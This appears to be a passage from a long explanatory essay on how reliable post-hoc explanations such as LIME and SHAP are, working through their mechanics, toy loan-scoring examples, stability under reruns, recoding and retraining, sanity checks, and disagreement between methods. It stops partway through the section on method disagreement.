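# How reliable are post-hoc explanations such as LIME and SHAP, and why their mechanics matter

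## What do LIME and SHAP compute, and what are they used for?

Researchers in explainable machine learning try to make the outputs of trained models understandable to people. Most of their work over the past decade has gone into post-hoc explanation methods, which are applied to a finished model to describe what it did without changing it. LIME (2016) and SHAP (2017) are among the most prominent. Each takes a single prediction and returns a short list of numbers, one for each input.

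Suppose a bank has records of past borrowers' incomes, debts, home ownership and whether they repaid. A learning algorithm uses these records to construct a function, f, that turns a new applicant's details into a score, and the bank lends when the score is high enough. That function is the model, and the details it takes in are its features. If f is a short weighted sum, the bank can print it and anyone can check it. But the bank may prefer a random forest, which averages the outputs of hundreds of decision trees, or a deep neural network with millions of internal numbers. Even if the bank printed one of these, nobody could work out from the printout why a particular applicant was refused.

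A local post-hoc explanation, computed after a model is trained, describes why the model made a particular prediction. The most common form is a feature attribution, which gives each feature a number for its contribution. For a model that scores applicants, these might be minus 12 points for debts, minus 5 for income and plus 3 for owning a home. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of such methods, describes this as distributing credit or blame for the prediction among the features.

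In *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) describe an explanation method as a function that takes the model, the data distribution and an input, and returns a short vector. They class it with means and p-values, as a summary of something too large to take in whole. One can therefore work out what the summary is before deciding whether it should be called an explanation.

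### LIME, step by step

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. "Model-agnostic" means that the method needs no access to the model's internals; it only feeds in inputs and records outputs. LIME relies on the idea that a function too complicated to describe as a whole may still be nearly linear around one input, and a linear function is easy to describe.

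1. LIME first translates the input into parts that a person can recognise. For a text these are its words, and for an image they are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. The model may work with something quite different internally. A string of ones and zeros records which parts are present, so the original input is a string of ones.
2. It then varies the input by switching off parts at random, often thousands of times. A word that LIME switches off disappears from the text, and a patch turns grey. For a loan application, the variations would be imaginary applicants with other incomes or debts.
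3. It queries the model on every variation and records the score.
4. It weights each variation by its closeness to the original. The weight is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the two and σ is a width that the user sets. The original has weight 1, and a distant variation has a weight close to 0.
5. Finally it fits a linear model g to the scores, choosing the coefficients that make the weighted sum of squared errors, Σ π(z)·(f(z) − g(z))², as small as possible, with π(z) the weight from the step before. To keep the result readable, LIME first picks out a limited number of features, ten for example, with a regression technique that drives minor coefficients to zero. The coefficients of g are the explanation.

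A positive coefficient means that nearby variations containing the part tend to score higher, and a negative coefficient means that they tend to score lower. Ribeiro and colleagues could explain a prediction of a forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds, using 5,000 variations on a laptop of the time. Explaining one prediction by Google's image network Inception took about ten minutes.

Ribeiro and colleagues themselves noted two of the limitations that come with this simplicity. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", patches of the image cannot explain the label well, because the tone is in all of them. And if f curves sharply even close to the input, no linear function will match it there. They suggested measuring how well g fits the variations and showing users that figure along with the coefficients.

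### SHAP values

SHAP is based on a rule that Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing what the players in a cooperative game earn together. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) treat a model's features as the players and divide among them the gap between a given prediction and the average prediction.

Suppose we learn a loan applicant's features one at a time. Before we learn any, the best guess at the model's score is its average over a reference dataset, such as the bank's past borrowers. Learning the applicant's income changes the expected score, and that change is income's contribution. Learning their debts changes it again, and once we know every feature, the expected score equals the model's actual prediction. Each feature's contribution generally depends on the order in which we learn the features, so Shapley's rule averages it over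 all possible orders. This average is the feature's SHAP value.

To carry this out, one needs a rule for what the model "predicts" when some lines are still closed, since most models cannot accept an application with blanks. That rule is the value function, v(S), where S is the set of known features. With d features in all, the SHAP value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

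where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. The second bracket is the move in the expected score when i joins the features in S. The first is the fraction of all d! orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

There are two standard value functions. Both fill the blanks with values from the reference dataset and average the resulting predictions, and they differ in which values they allow:

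- interventional: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ], which draws the unknown features independently of the known ones;
- observational: v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ], which draws them conditionally on the known ones.

If the clerk knows only that the applicant has a high income, the interventional version fills in the debts of any past borrower, while the observational version fills in the debts of past borrowers who also had high incomes. Sarpong and Commey note that the two versions agree in general only when the features are independent. Which version is right is disputed.

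Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the observational version. Because that is hard to compute, they approximated it by assuming independence, which yields the interventional version, as Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) pointed out in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. KernelSHAP, the general-purpose algorithm from Lundberg and Lee's 2017 paper, therefore approximates interventional SHAP values (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2023, *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*). People mainly use the interventional version.

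Lundberg and Lee justify the Shapley formula with a uniqueness theorem. They consider attributions in which a constant plus the features' numbers approximates the prediction, and they impose three conditions. The sum must equal the prediction exactly. A feature that is missing from the input must get zero. If the model changes so that a feature's contribution stays the same or grows, regardless of which other features are present, that feature's number must not fall. Only the Shapley formula meets all three. The theorem supports dividing the gap between the constant and the prediction in this way, but it applies only after the value function has been fixed and doesn't help choose one.

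### One prediction worked out in full

Let a toy model score loan applicants on two yes-or-no features. The first, x₁, is 1 if the applicant has a steady job and 0 otherwise. The second, x₂, is 1 if the applicant owns a home. The model is

f = 3·x₁ + 2·x₁·x₂.

A steady job adds 3 points, and a home adds 2 more only if the borrower has a steady job. The second term is an interaction, a part of the model that depends on several features jointly and can't be split into separate effects. Suppose each feature is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability among past borrowers. Because the features are independent, the two value functions are the same here, so there is only one set of SHAP values to find.

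The applicant has a job and a home, so the input is (1, 1) and the prediction is 3 + 2 = 5. A quarter of borrowers score 5, a quarter score 3 and the other half score 0, so the average prediction is 2. The SHAP values must add up to the difference between the applicant's prediction and the average, which is 3.

| What is known | Calculation | Value function v |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | average over all four cases | 2 |
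| Steady job | 3 + 2 × ½ | 4 |
| Home | ½ × 5 + ½ × 0 | 2.5 |
| Both | 3 + 2 | 5 |

There are two orders. If the clerk reads the job first, the expected score goes from 2 to 4 and then, with the home, from 4 to 5: the job contributes 2 and the home 1. If the home comes first, the score goes from 2 to 2.5 and then to 5, so the home contributes 0.5 and the job 2.5. Averaging the two orders gives

φ₁ = (2 + 2.5) / 2 = 2.25 and φ₂ = (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75,

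and 2.25 + 0.75 = 3, as it should be.

The values 2.25 and 0.75 depend on the scoring rule, this applicant, and how common jobs and home ownership are among the reference borrowers. Neither number appears in the rule itself. The bank awards either 2 points or none for owning a home, so it would be a mistake to read "home: 0.75" as the points awarded.

Two features give four sets to evaluate, but twenty give more than a million, and each set requires averaging over the reference data. KernelSHAP avoids evaluating them all by sampling some of the sets and fitting a linear model to the results, much as LIME does. Lundberg and Lee proved that, with one particular choice of weights, this regression returns the exact Shapley values when it covers all the sets. LIME's weights shrink with distance from the input, whereas KernelSHAP gives a set of s of the d features a weight of (d − 1) divided by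 the product of s, d − s and the number of sets of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set, which forces the fit to match the average prediction and the actual prediction, respectively.

In the toy model, the constant must be 2 and the two coefficients must sum to 3. Knowing only the job moves the expected score by 2, and knowing only the home moves it by 0.5. These add up to 2.5, which is 0.5 short of 3. Both sets have the same weight, so least squares splits the remaining 0.5 equally, and the coefficients are again 2.25 for the job and 0.75 for the home.

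LIME's ordinary weights give a different result. If the variations are the four possible applicants, with straight-line distance and a width σ of 1, the weights are 1 for the applicant herself, about 0.37 for each of the two who differ from her in one feature, and about 0.14 for the one with neither job nor home. The best linear fit, with a constant term, has a coefficient of about 4.46 for the job and 1.46 for the home. Each coefficient is a slope, the fitted change in score when that feature goes from 0 to 1 near this applicant, and the two need not add up to 3.

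### Gradients, counterfactuals and anchors

Gradient explanations, in their plain form, instead return the gradient of f at the input, which gives, for each feature, the rate at which the score would change under a very small change in that feature. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) analyses this form. There are also two well-known variants. SmoothGrad smooths the gradient, and integrated gradients accumulates it along a path from a baseline input to the actual one.

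A counterfactual explanation is a changed input that would have received a different decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed the idea for automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. In their example, an applicant with an income of £30,000 is refused a loan but would have got it with £45,000. Ideally the change is as small as possible, but several different small changes may each alter the decision. Wachter and colleagues thought that offering a selection would often help people more than offering only the nearest one.

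Anchors are if-then rules. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, define an anchor as a set of conditions that the input meets, where variations of the input that also meet them almost always get the same label. The share that get the same label is the rule's precision, and the experiments required it to be at least 95 percent. The rule's coverage is the share of all variations that meet its conditions. For a model that predicted whether loans would go bad, one anchor had a single condition, a FICO score (an American credit rating) of 649 or below.

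Bordt and colleagues regard counterfactuals and anchors as clearer than attributions, because the question each one addresses is plain. A counterfactual shows what would have to change for a different outcome, and an anchor shows which similar inputs get the same outcome. Attributions are supposed to show which features were important for the prediction, but "important" has no single agreed meaning.

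### What people hope to do with them

People first hoped to use these explanations for debugging, and the LIME paper gives a vivid example. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94 percent of the posts held back for testing. LIME's explanation of one prediction revealed a flaw that the test accuracy had not shown. The explanation gave large weights to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism class. On web pages about the same two subjects, the classifier's accuracy was 57.3 percent.

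They also tested whether people would notice such a fault. They deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it in effect learned to detect snow. They then showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course, first without explanations and then with them. After the students saw the explanations, the number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as something it might be using rose from 12 to 25. The group was small and there was no comparison group. The students also saw the same pictures twice, which may have helped them notice the snow even without LIME, and the flaw was one that is easy to show by highlighting part of an image. The experiment is therefore good evidence that an explanation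 can expose a glaring fault, though the evidence is weak for faults that nobody has planted.

People also hope to use explanations to detect discrimination. Ribeiro and colleagues computed anchors for a model that predicted whether released prisoners would be arrested again. One of the rules for "re-arrested" combined being male, black and unmarried with having one to five prior offences and a crime not against property. Race and gender featured so prominently that they said the model would be unfair if used for bail decisions. Such a finding would help an auditor, but it is much harder to say whether an explanation in which race does not appear should reassure one.

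Explanations serve different aims for the people a decision affects. Wachter and colleagues list three: understanding why the decision was made, having grounds to contest it, and learning what to change to get a better result next time. They argue that none of these requires revealing the system's internal logic, which is why counterfactuals appealed to them. They were writing about the European Union's data protection regulation, in which they found no legally binding right to an explanation. The EU's later AI Act does contain such a right, in Article 86, and some researchers have proposed using post-hoc methods to meet the Act's requirements.

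LIME and SHAP are also used in science. Lundberg and Lee list "understanding of the process being modeled" among the benefits of interpreting a model correctly, and a researcher with an accurate model of disease risk will want to know which factors drive the disease. This use requires more of an explanation than the others do, because a SHAP value describes the model f, and f may predict well from features that have no influence on the outcome. Janzing and colleagues separate the two questions. They point out that an algorithm's inputs cause its output, whatever the causal relations between the corresponding things in the world. A large SHAP value for home ownership in the bank's model therefore doesn't imply that buying a home makes anyone more likely to repay.

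Errors are also easier to detect in some of these uses than in others. A developer who suspects the word "Posting" can delete it, retrain the model and see what happens. A refused applicant has only a letter from the bank, with no access to the model, and usually can't tell a good explanation from a poor one.

Doubts about the methods came early. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) noted that explanations are meant to establish trust in a model but are not obviously trustworthy themselves, and pointed to sources of uncertainty in LIME. According to Günther and colleagues, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin called on people that same year to stop using post-hoc methods because they can be "misleading and often wrong". The first of two claims to examine is therefore that the methods are unreliable.

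The second is about what people need to know before they can judge the methods. Bordt and von Luxburg call a precise understanding of the methods' mechanics "a good first step" toward an informed discussion of what they can achieve. A stricter reading would be that nobody can say what the methods achieve until someone has that understanding. An auditor who runs LIME twice on the same refusal and gets two different lists has reason to worry even without any theory, but may need theory to say what either list was measuring.

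## Do explanations stay the same when they should, and change when they should?

An explanation is stable if it changes little when nothing relevant to it has changed, and faithful if it reflects what the model does. If two runs of LIME give an auditor different lists for the same applicant, model and settings, the explanation is plainly unstable. Stability is harder to judge when something has changed, because we must then decide whether the change should affect the explanation. For example, the applicant's income may differ by a few pounds, an analyst may have replaced exact ages with age bands, or the bank may have retrained its model or switched to another that is just as accurate. An explanation can also be too stable, staying the same even when the model has become nonsense.

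### Repeated runs

LIME and KernelSHAP rely on random sampling, so a second run gives different numbers. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) points out that LIME's coefficients can differ in size and even in sign from one run to the next.

The size of the differences depends on the number of samples. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, trained a random forest of 200 trees on a 1994 extract from the US census to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Patel then explained the same model's predictions for the same 120 people several times, changing only the random seed. KernelSHAP evaluated 1,500 of the 4,096 possible subsets of the twelve features, and LIME used 5,000 variations. At these settings, changing the seed altered the explanations only slightly. Between two runs, age's share of the total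 attribution typically moved by 0.09 percentage points for KernelSHAP and 0.44 for LIME. The rank correlation between two runs' orderings of the features, which is 1 when the orderings are identical, was 0.997 for KernelSHAP and 0.944 for LIME.

Random sampling affects LIME's explanations more when there are fewer variations. In *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) show two LIME explanations of the same prediction about a criminal defendant, one computed with 100 variations and the other with 2,000, that contradict each other. Someone who had only the first explanation would have no warning of this.

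BayesLIME and BayesSHAP address this by attaching an interval to each number. They keep the weighted linear fit but treat its coefficients as uncertain. They assume that each score equals the linear prediction plus a random error, and they allow larger errors for variations with low weight. Bayes' rule then gives a probability distribution for each coefficient. Its centre is the number LIME or KernelSHAP would have returned from the same variations, and its spread gives a 95 percent interval. For the defendant, the intervals from 100 variations overlap so much that nobody could say which feature matters most. With 2,000 variations, the intervals are narrow, and being female clearly has the largest coefficient.

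Slack and colleagues tested the intervals by computing them from 100 variations and checking how often they contained the value obtained from 10,000. Ideally, they would contain it 95 percent of the time. Across two tables of personal data and several kinds of image, the rate ranged from 91.4 to 97.2 percent for BayesLIME and from 87.9 to 98.4 percent for BayesSHAP.

The same calculation gives an estimate of how many further variations a user needs:

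G = 4s² / [ π̄ · (W/q)² ] − S.

Here S is the number of variations already drawn, s² measures how far the linear fit is from the model's scores on them, π̄ is their average weight, W is the interval width the user will accept, and q is a constant from the normal distribution (1.96 for 95 percent). Because W is squared, halving the interval width takes about four times as many variations. For pictures of the handwritten digit 4, the estimates ranged from 200 to 5,000 at the loosest setting and up to 20,000 at stricter ones. A fixed default number of variations will therefore be more than some inputs need and too low for others.

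An exact algorithm can compute SHAP values for models built from decision trees, so users of these models don't need to sample feature sets. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) used it for their tree models in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*.

A more stable linear fit does not describe a curved model any better. Slack and colleagues prove that, as the number of variations grows without limit, the interval around each coefficient shrinks to zero, while the error term settles at the linear model's own misfit. In Patel's experiment, two runs of LIME on the same forest agreed on age's share to within about half a percentage point, yet the typical linear fit accounted for only about 55 percent of the weighted variation in the scores it was fitted to. A user who sees a narrow interval learns that another run would give nearly the same number, but not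 how well that number describes the model.

### Small changes to the input

An explanation of one loan application ought to hold for another that is almost identical. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, turned this demand into a measurement. If e(x) is the explanation of input x, their measure is

L(x) = max ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖,

where x′ ranges over all inputs within a small distance of x (0.1 in their experiments). It is a local version of what mathematicians call a Lipschitz constant. An L of 10 means that for some neighbour of x the explanation moves ten times as far as the input does. No value is correct in itself, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used the measure to compare methods, with a search algorithm that looked for the worst neighbour of each input.

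On a toy problem with two features, LIME and SHAP gave steady explanations of a linear classifier and erratic ones of a small neural network. Adding random noise to an image of a handwritten digit barely changed the probability that a network assigned to the digit, but it dramatically changed the explanations from LIME and from occlusion, a method that covers parts of the image and records how the score changes. A search also found an almost indistinguishable copy of a photograph of a bull mastiff. The network's probability for the breed was 0.7308 for one image and 0.7307 for the other, but their gradient explanations looked very different. Overall, the gradient methods were steadier than LIME and SHAP.

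The measure penalizes any method that samples at random. Two runs of LIME on the same input already differ, so as x′ approaches x, the numerator stays above zero while the denominator shrinks, and the ratio can grow without limit. Unless the experimenter fixes the random draws, part of LIME's poor score is noise from repeated runs. A result from Slack and colleagues is consistent with this. They applied the same measure to 40 test points from each of four datasets and found BayesLIME and BayesSHAP 53 percent more stable on average than LIME and SHAP, although BayesSHAP showed no significant gain on one dataset. Given the same variations, the Bayesian versions would have returned the same coefficients as the originals, so the gain must come from how they chose their variations, which was to query the model where the explanation was most uncertain.

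The gradients in the bull mastiff example differ because the network itself behaves differently at the two inputs. Sampling noise cannot be the cause, because a plain gradient involves no sampling. Suppose, for example, that a bank awards one point for each £1,000 of income up to £30,000 and nothing above that. An applicant with £29,900 scores 29.9 and one with £30,100 scores 30. The gradient is one point per £1,000 for the first applicant and zero for the second. Both explanations are correct, and a method that gave the two applicants the same gradient would be wrong about at least one of them.

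Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, searched for such cases. They altered images too slightly for people to see the difference, and required the predicted label to stay the same. In the examples reproduced in *Seven Myths in Machine Learning Research* (2019), the highlighted regions still moved to parts of the picture that no person would think important. This happened with plain gradients, with integrated gradients and with DeepLIFT, which compares the activity inside the network with its activity on a reference input. Ghorbani and colleagues blamed the network for behaving so differently at two neighbouring points, and did not conclude that the methods were broken.

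An explanation can change a lot while the prediction stays the same. For example, the function f = x₁² + x₂² equals 1 at both (1, 0) and (0, 1). Its gradient is (2, 0) at the first point, so all the importance lies with the first feature, and (0, 2) at the second point, so all the importance lies with the second feature. Moving between the points along the circle shifts the importance from one feature to the other without changing the score. In a network that takes in thousands of pixels, the surfaces of equal score can bend so sharply that a change too small to see is enough to alter the explanation.

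Two theoretical results tie the stability of explanations to the smoothness of the model. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves an upper limit on how fast explanations can change for SmoothGrad and for C-LIME, a version of LIME for continuous inputs. The limit rises in proportion to the model's steepest gradient and falls as the method averages over a wider neighbourhood. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (Khan, Hill and colleagues, 2022) links the probability that similar inputs get similar explanations to the probability that the model is smooth around them, and checks the link on simulated and real data. A large L alone therefore does not show whether the method or the model is at fault.

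Explanations can be tested on models simple enough that each feature's contribution can be calculated directly. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) did this with logistic regression and naive Bayes. LIME appeared to be the least robust of the methods compared, but it was also the most accurate by two of the similarity measures. Stability is evidently a poor measure of correctness. Patel makes the same point by noting that a method that returned the same numbers for every input would be perfectly stable.

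Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola think an explanation should sometimes be more stable than the model it describes, depending on its purpose. They imagine an image classifier that relies partly on the object and partly on background noise, with different noisy pixels mattering in different pictures. A developer debugging the classifier needs to see those pixels, but a scientist who wants to learn about the objects is better served by an explanation that leaves them out. For the scientist's use, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola would demand more stability of the explanation than of the model. This seems right as long as the scientist knows the explanation has been smoothed, because it then summarizes the model's behaviour over a whole neighbourhood of inputs and may no longer match what the model did with the one input in question.

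### Recoded features

Before training a model, analysts routinely decide how to represent each feature, such as whether to keep ages in years or sort them into bands, and whether to merge small ethnic groups into one category. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025) examined how such choices affect SHAP, using census records of 46,144 people in Virginia and a model made of many decision trees that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. For one person, age was the most important feature, with a SHAP value of magnitude 0.99. The researchers then replaced every age with a typical age for its band, using twelve equal bands, without changing the model. The magnitude fell to 0.37, and age dropped to fifth place.

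For the dataset as a whole, they retrained the model with each new set of bands. With five or ten bands, age moved by as many as 20 places in some people's rankings, and where it had been the top feature, it often fell by three to five places. The data have only eight features, so a move of 20 places is only possible if the ranking counts each value of a categorical feature, such as each occupation, as a separate entry. A feature can drop many places in such a list by falling below many entries with tiny values.

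A faithful explanation should show some of this change. Age became more important, on average, as the number of bands grew. A model that is given only whether someone is under 50 cannot use age to distinguish a 30-year-old from a 40-year-old, so age explains less of the difference between its predictions. Hwang and colleagues also point out that a company could deliberately choose bands that make a legally sensitive feature look unimportant.

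Patel's experiment separates the effects better because the forest stayed fixed and every comparison was measured against the variation between repeated runs. Patel replaced each person's age with the midpoint of an age band before it reached the model, using bands of equal width or bands containing equal numbers of people. For each person, Patel measured how much the explanation's number for age changed. The table gives the typical change as a multiple of the change from a re-run alone, and the share of the 120 people whose predicted class changed.

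| Age bands | KernelSHAP | LIME | Predicted class changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, equal width | 59.4 | 3.2 | 5.8% |
| 5, equal width | 9.1 | 0.59 | 1.7% |
| 10, equal width | 3.4 | 0.06 | 0.8% |
| 3, equal numbers | 17.0 | 1.15 | 1.7% |
| 5, equal numbers | 9.9 | 0.99 | 3.3% |
| 10, equal numbers | 2.4 | 0.10 | 0.8% |

Every recoding of age changed KernelSHAP's explanations by more than re-running the method did, but LIME's explanations changed by more than their re-run noise only when age was grouped into three bands. Without the comparison to noise, a researcher would have counted all six LIME results as effects of the recoding. The recoding barely reduced the model's accuracy, and most people kept the same predicted class. Even so, depending on the bands, between 45 and 94 percent of people kept their class but had a SHAP value for age that changed by more than it would in 95 percent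 of re-runs.

The noise level is very small, however, so a change can be many times larger and still be small. The largest typical change in age's share, with three bands of equal width, was about 5 percent of the total attribution. The three most important features were typically the same before and after, and the median rank correlation never fell below 0.979. Someone who reads only the top of the list would notice nothing, though someone who compares the size of age's contribution with that of occupation might. These results come from one feature, one dataset and one kind of model, so they cannot refute the larger shifts that Hwang and colleagues found under other conditions.

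Patel also proved that, for KernelSHAP, putting a banding step in front of a frozen model is equivalent to explaining the original model for a different person, with the reference dataset altered in the same way. With three age bands of equal width, everyone younger than 41.3 is assigned an age of 29.2. An 18-year-old is therefore explained as someone more than eleven years older, so we should expect the explanation to change.

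LIME's apparent stability may have little to do with reliability. SHAP values must add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, so any change in the prediction must change at least one feature's value. LIME's fit has a constant term that can absorb the change. A straight line fitted across several age bands will also tend to average out the steps between them, and LIME's sampling noise may hide any remaining effect. Patel's experiment could not separate these possible causes. The standard LIME software sorts continuous features into quartiles unless the user turns that setting off, so many users have recoded their data without deciding to.

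### Retrained models and equally accurate ones

A bank that retrains its model every few months will want to know whether old explanations still hold. The recoding experiments provide only limited evidence. Patel trained a second forest on ages already sorted into bands and compared its explanations of 60 people with those of the first forest. Age's share of the attribution typically moved by 2.0 percent of the total for SHAP and 0.7 percent for LIME, about twice as much as when the original forest received ages in five bands. But the second forest differed in both its training and its input, as did the retrained models of Hwang and colleagues. A clean test would retrain the same algorithm on the same data, changing only the random seed. Neither study includes one, so the effect of retraining alone remains poorly measured here.

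The evidence on switching between different kinds of model is better. Bordt and colleagues used a dataset of diabetes patients with ten features, such as blood pressure and body mass index, to predict whether each patient's disease would progress more than the median over the following year. A linear regression was right for 71 percent of the test patients and a random forest for 74 percent, and the two gave the same answer for 94 percent. Yet even for patients on whom the models agreed, the SHAP explanations could be quite different. The evidence consists of charts for individual patients. The supplement shows the first six in the test set, so the researchers did not pick those six to make the point, but they do not report how large the difference is on average.

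Counterfactual explanations did not transfer between models any better. Using a German credit dataset, Bordt and colleagues generated changes to a typical applicant's data that would alter a tree-based model's decision. Fewer than half of these changes also altered the decision of a logistic regression, although the two models were about equally accurate (76 and 74 percent). On a breast cancer dataset, they found many single-feature changes that would reverse a linear model's decision, but there were none for a random forest with a similarly low error.

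Explanations can differ even when two models give the same score to everyone in the data. Suppose half of past borrowers have a steady job and own a home, and the other half have neither. One bank scores applicants with f = 5·x₁ and another with f = 5·x₂, where x₁ is 1 for people with a job, x₂ is 1 for people with a home, and both are otherwise 0. Each borrower gets the same score from both banks. For an applicant with a job and a home, interventional SHAP gives 2.5 to the job and 0 to the home at the first bank, and the reverse at the second. The explanations differ because the method mixes feature values to create applicants with only a job or only a home, who don't appear in the data and whom the two models score differently. Observational SHAP gives 1.25 to each feature at both banks, because knowing either feature reveals the other.

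Whether this counts as instability depends on what the reader wants to know. For an auditor who asks which features a bank's formula uses, the interventional answers are right, and they shouldn't be expected to agree. A refused applicant has more reason to call this instability, because the bank could have chosen the other model with almost no loss of accuracy and would then have given her a different reason for the same refusal. Bordt and colleagues argue that the exact shape of the learned function is to some extent arbitrary, and that the explanations are therefore arbitrary too. I think the fault lies more with the choice of model than with SHAP, because the explanation can accurately describe a function that nobody had a strong reason to prefer.

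### Explanations that barely react to the model

A method can pass every stability test if its explanations don't depend on the model at all. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests to detect this problem in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. The tests are for saliency maps, which show attributions for an image by highlighting the important pixels.

In the first test, the experimenter erases what the network has learned by replacing its trained parameters with random numbers, all at once or layer by layer, and compares the maps before and after. In the second, the experimenter shuffles the labels in the training data, so a picture of a dog may be labelled "teapot", and trains a new network on them. This network can memorise its examples, but there is no true relation between pictures and labels for it to learn. If its maps look the same as the original network's, they cannot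 be showing what the original network learned about that relation. Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps using rank correlations and two measures of visual similarity.

According to the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), the popular methods Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps did not depend on the network's parameters or its training data, even though both methods had done well on other measures of quality. Guided Backpropagation discards negative values as the gradient passes back through the network. A developer using it to look for a fault could see much the same map whether or not the network was sound. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied both tests to networks that locate objects in a picture, on the same reasoning that a map that doesn't depend on the parameters is no help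 in debugging.

Later work found that the failures do not extend to gradient methods in general, but it also raised doubts about what passing the test means. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), every method that left the gradient unmodified reacted when the network's parameters became random, including DeepLIFT and a variant of it that approximates SHAP values. However, the paper suggests that random parameters may make the network's function rougher and its gradients noisier, so a map could change a great deal simply because it has filled with noise. Failing the test is still strong evidence against a method, but passing it shows only that the method responds to the network in some way. Bordt and colleagues similarly argue that such checks can rule out unreasonable methods but cannot settle which of two reasonable explanations is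 more correct.

Bordt and colleagues made a similar comparison for SHAP. They trained a linear regression on a breast cancer dataset with 30 features describing cell nuclei, and it classified 96 percent of the test samples correctly. The same kind of model trained on random labels was only 36 percent accurate, but the SHAP explanations of the two models were hard to tell apart.

This can't be quite the same failure as Guided Backpropagation's, though it looks similar, because SHAP values depend on what the model has learned. For a linear model, the interventional SHAP value of a feature is its coefficient multiplied by the difference between the sample's value and the average value, so changing the coefficients changes the SHAP values. But that difference is the same under both models, so a sample with unusually large nuclei will tend to get a long bar for size from either one. Bordt and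 colleagues also scaled each set of bars to the same total length and judged the likeness by eye, without computing a correlation as Adebayo and colleagues did. Their comparison is therefore weak evidence that SHAP ignores the model. It is better evidence that people can't tell from the bars whether the model has learned anything, which its accuracy on the test samples shows immediately.

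## Why do different methods explain the same prediction differently?

An auditor can keep the model, the applicant and the data fixed and still get conflicting explanations by switching methods. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of the 25, 22 almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the explanations disagreed.

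They judged whether explanations disagreed by looking at which features ranked highest, usually the top five to ten, and at the order and signs of those features. Almost none of them counted a difference in the numbers as disagreement. All but one thought the numbers from different methods weren't comparable, since a LIME coefficient and a SHAP value are on different scales. One had seen two explanations of a refused loan in which bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one and against it in the other. That person would have trusted the prediction with the first explanation but not with the second.

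### How much the methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. Suppose two methods explain a refusal. The first ranks the top features as debts (−), income (−) and home (+), and the second ranks them as income (−), debts (+) and home (+).

| Measure | What it counts | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | share of top features that are in both lists | 1 |
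| Rank agreement | share in both lists at the same position | 1/3 |
| Sign agreement | share in both lists with the same sign | 2/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | share with the same position and sign | 1/3 |
| Rank correlation | similarity of two orderings of chosen features, from −1 to 1 | 0.5 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | share of pairs of chosen features in the same order | 2/3 |

They compared six methods: LIME, KernelSHAP, plain gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients, and gradient × input, which multiplies each feature's gradient by the feature's value. They used records of 4,937 criminal defendants with seven features, the German credit dataset with twenty, news sentences, and photographs. The models ranged from logistic regression to deep networks. For methods that sample, they increased the number of samples until the explanations stopped changing noticeably. For the defendants,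 KernelSHAP covered all 128 subsets of features, so its values were exact. Random variation between runs can therefore explain little of the disagreement on the defendants' records.

For a neural network that classified the defendants as high or low risk, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on several defendants, meaning that features ranked high in one explanation tended to rank low in the other. Feature agreement looked better, but Krishna and colleagues computed it for the top five of only seven features, so any two lists had to share at least three features and the measure could not fall below 0.6.

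Disagreement was greater on the German credit data and greater still on the news sentences. For the 11 most important words in a sentence, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1. Two random rankings of the words in an average sentence, which has about 44 words, would score about 0.02, so the methods did better than chance but not by enough to help a reader. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely when both used the same patches as features, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, compared pixel by pixel, had a correlation of 0.001.

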